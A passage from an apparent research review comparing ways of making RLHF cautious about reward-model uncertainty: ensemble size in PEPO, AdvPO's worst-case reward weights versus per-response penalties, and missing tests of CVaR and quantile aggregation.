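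PEPO needed only two or three members, and adding more made the two 7-billion-parameter models worse because each member learned from less data. The theory also supports using the smallest ensemble that is pessimistic enough, but its formula requires 16 members at 95 per cent confidence even for a single prompt with two possible responses. The experiments did not try other aggregation rules, so they don't show how much of the gain came from using the minimum.

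### Caution for each response or for the whole policy

Zhang and colleagues compared applying caution to each response separately with applying it to the policy as a whole. Their reward is a weighted sum of features from a reward model's last layer, and many sets of weights are consistent with the preference data. Their method, AdvPO, optimises the policy against the single set of these weights that is worst for the policy as a whole. They prove that this is less conservative than penalising each response for its own uncertainty.

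AdvPO won 43.0 per cent of dialogue comparisons and lost 30.5 per cent against a variance penalty from an ensemble of three reward models. On summarisation, it won 77 per cent and lost 20 per cent. People and GPT-4 together judged the comparisons. However, the three reward models in the ensemble had 3 billion parameters each, while AdvPO used a 7-billion-parameter reward model.

A closer comparison tested AdvPO against a method that applies the same uncertainty estimate to each response separately. AdvPO won 36.0 to 24.5 on dialogue and 67 to 30 on summarisation. Even this test changed two things at once, because AdvPO also measures reward relative to a set of good reference responses. The full method beat a version without these references 36.5 to 30.5 on dialogue and 74 to 17 on summarisation, so the references may explain much of its advantage on summarisation.

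### Comparisons that are still missing

No published experiment appears to compare CVaR, or any quantile other than the median, with the usual rules on an ensemble of reward models. *UMM-RM* (2025) lists the mean, the minimum and mean-minus-variance in its survey of ensemble methods, and *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) uses the same three as baselines. *Quantile of Means* (2026) takes a quantile across an ensemble, but uses it to make an agent optimistic enough to explore. The nearest evidence comes from work in other settings, such as Jain and colleagues' use of vetoes by several judges and Brown and colleagues' use of CVaR over reward functions in small planning problems.

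With five ensemble members, CVaR over the worst 20 per cent is the same as the minimum, so a useful test of CVaR would have to average over a larger share. The second-lowest of five scores lies between the minimum and the median, so its results would probably fall between theirs. In Eisenstein and colleagues' tests, the minimum and the median were only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points apart. At win rates near 89 per cent, detecting a difference of 0.6 points at two standard errors would take more than 20,000 separate prompts for each rule, though fewer if both rules used the same prompts.
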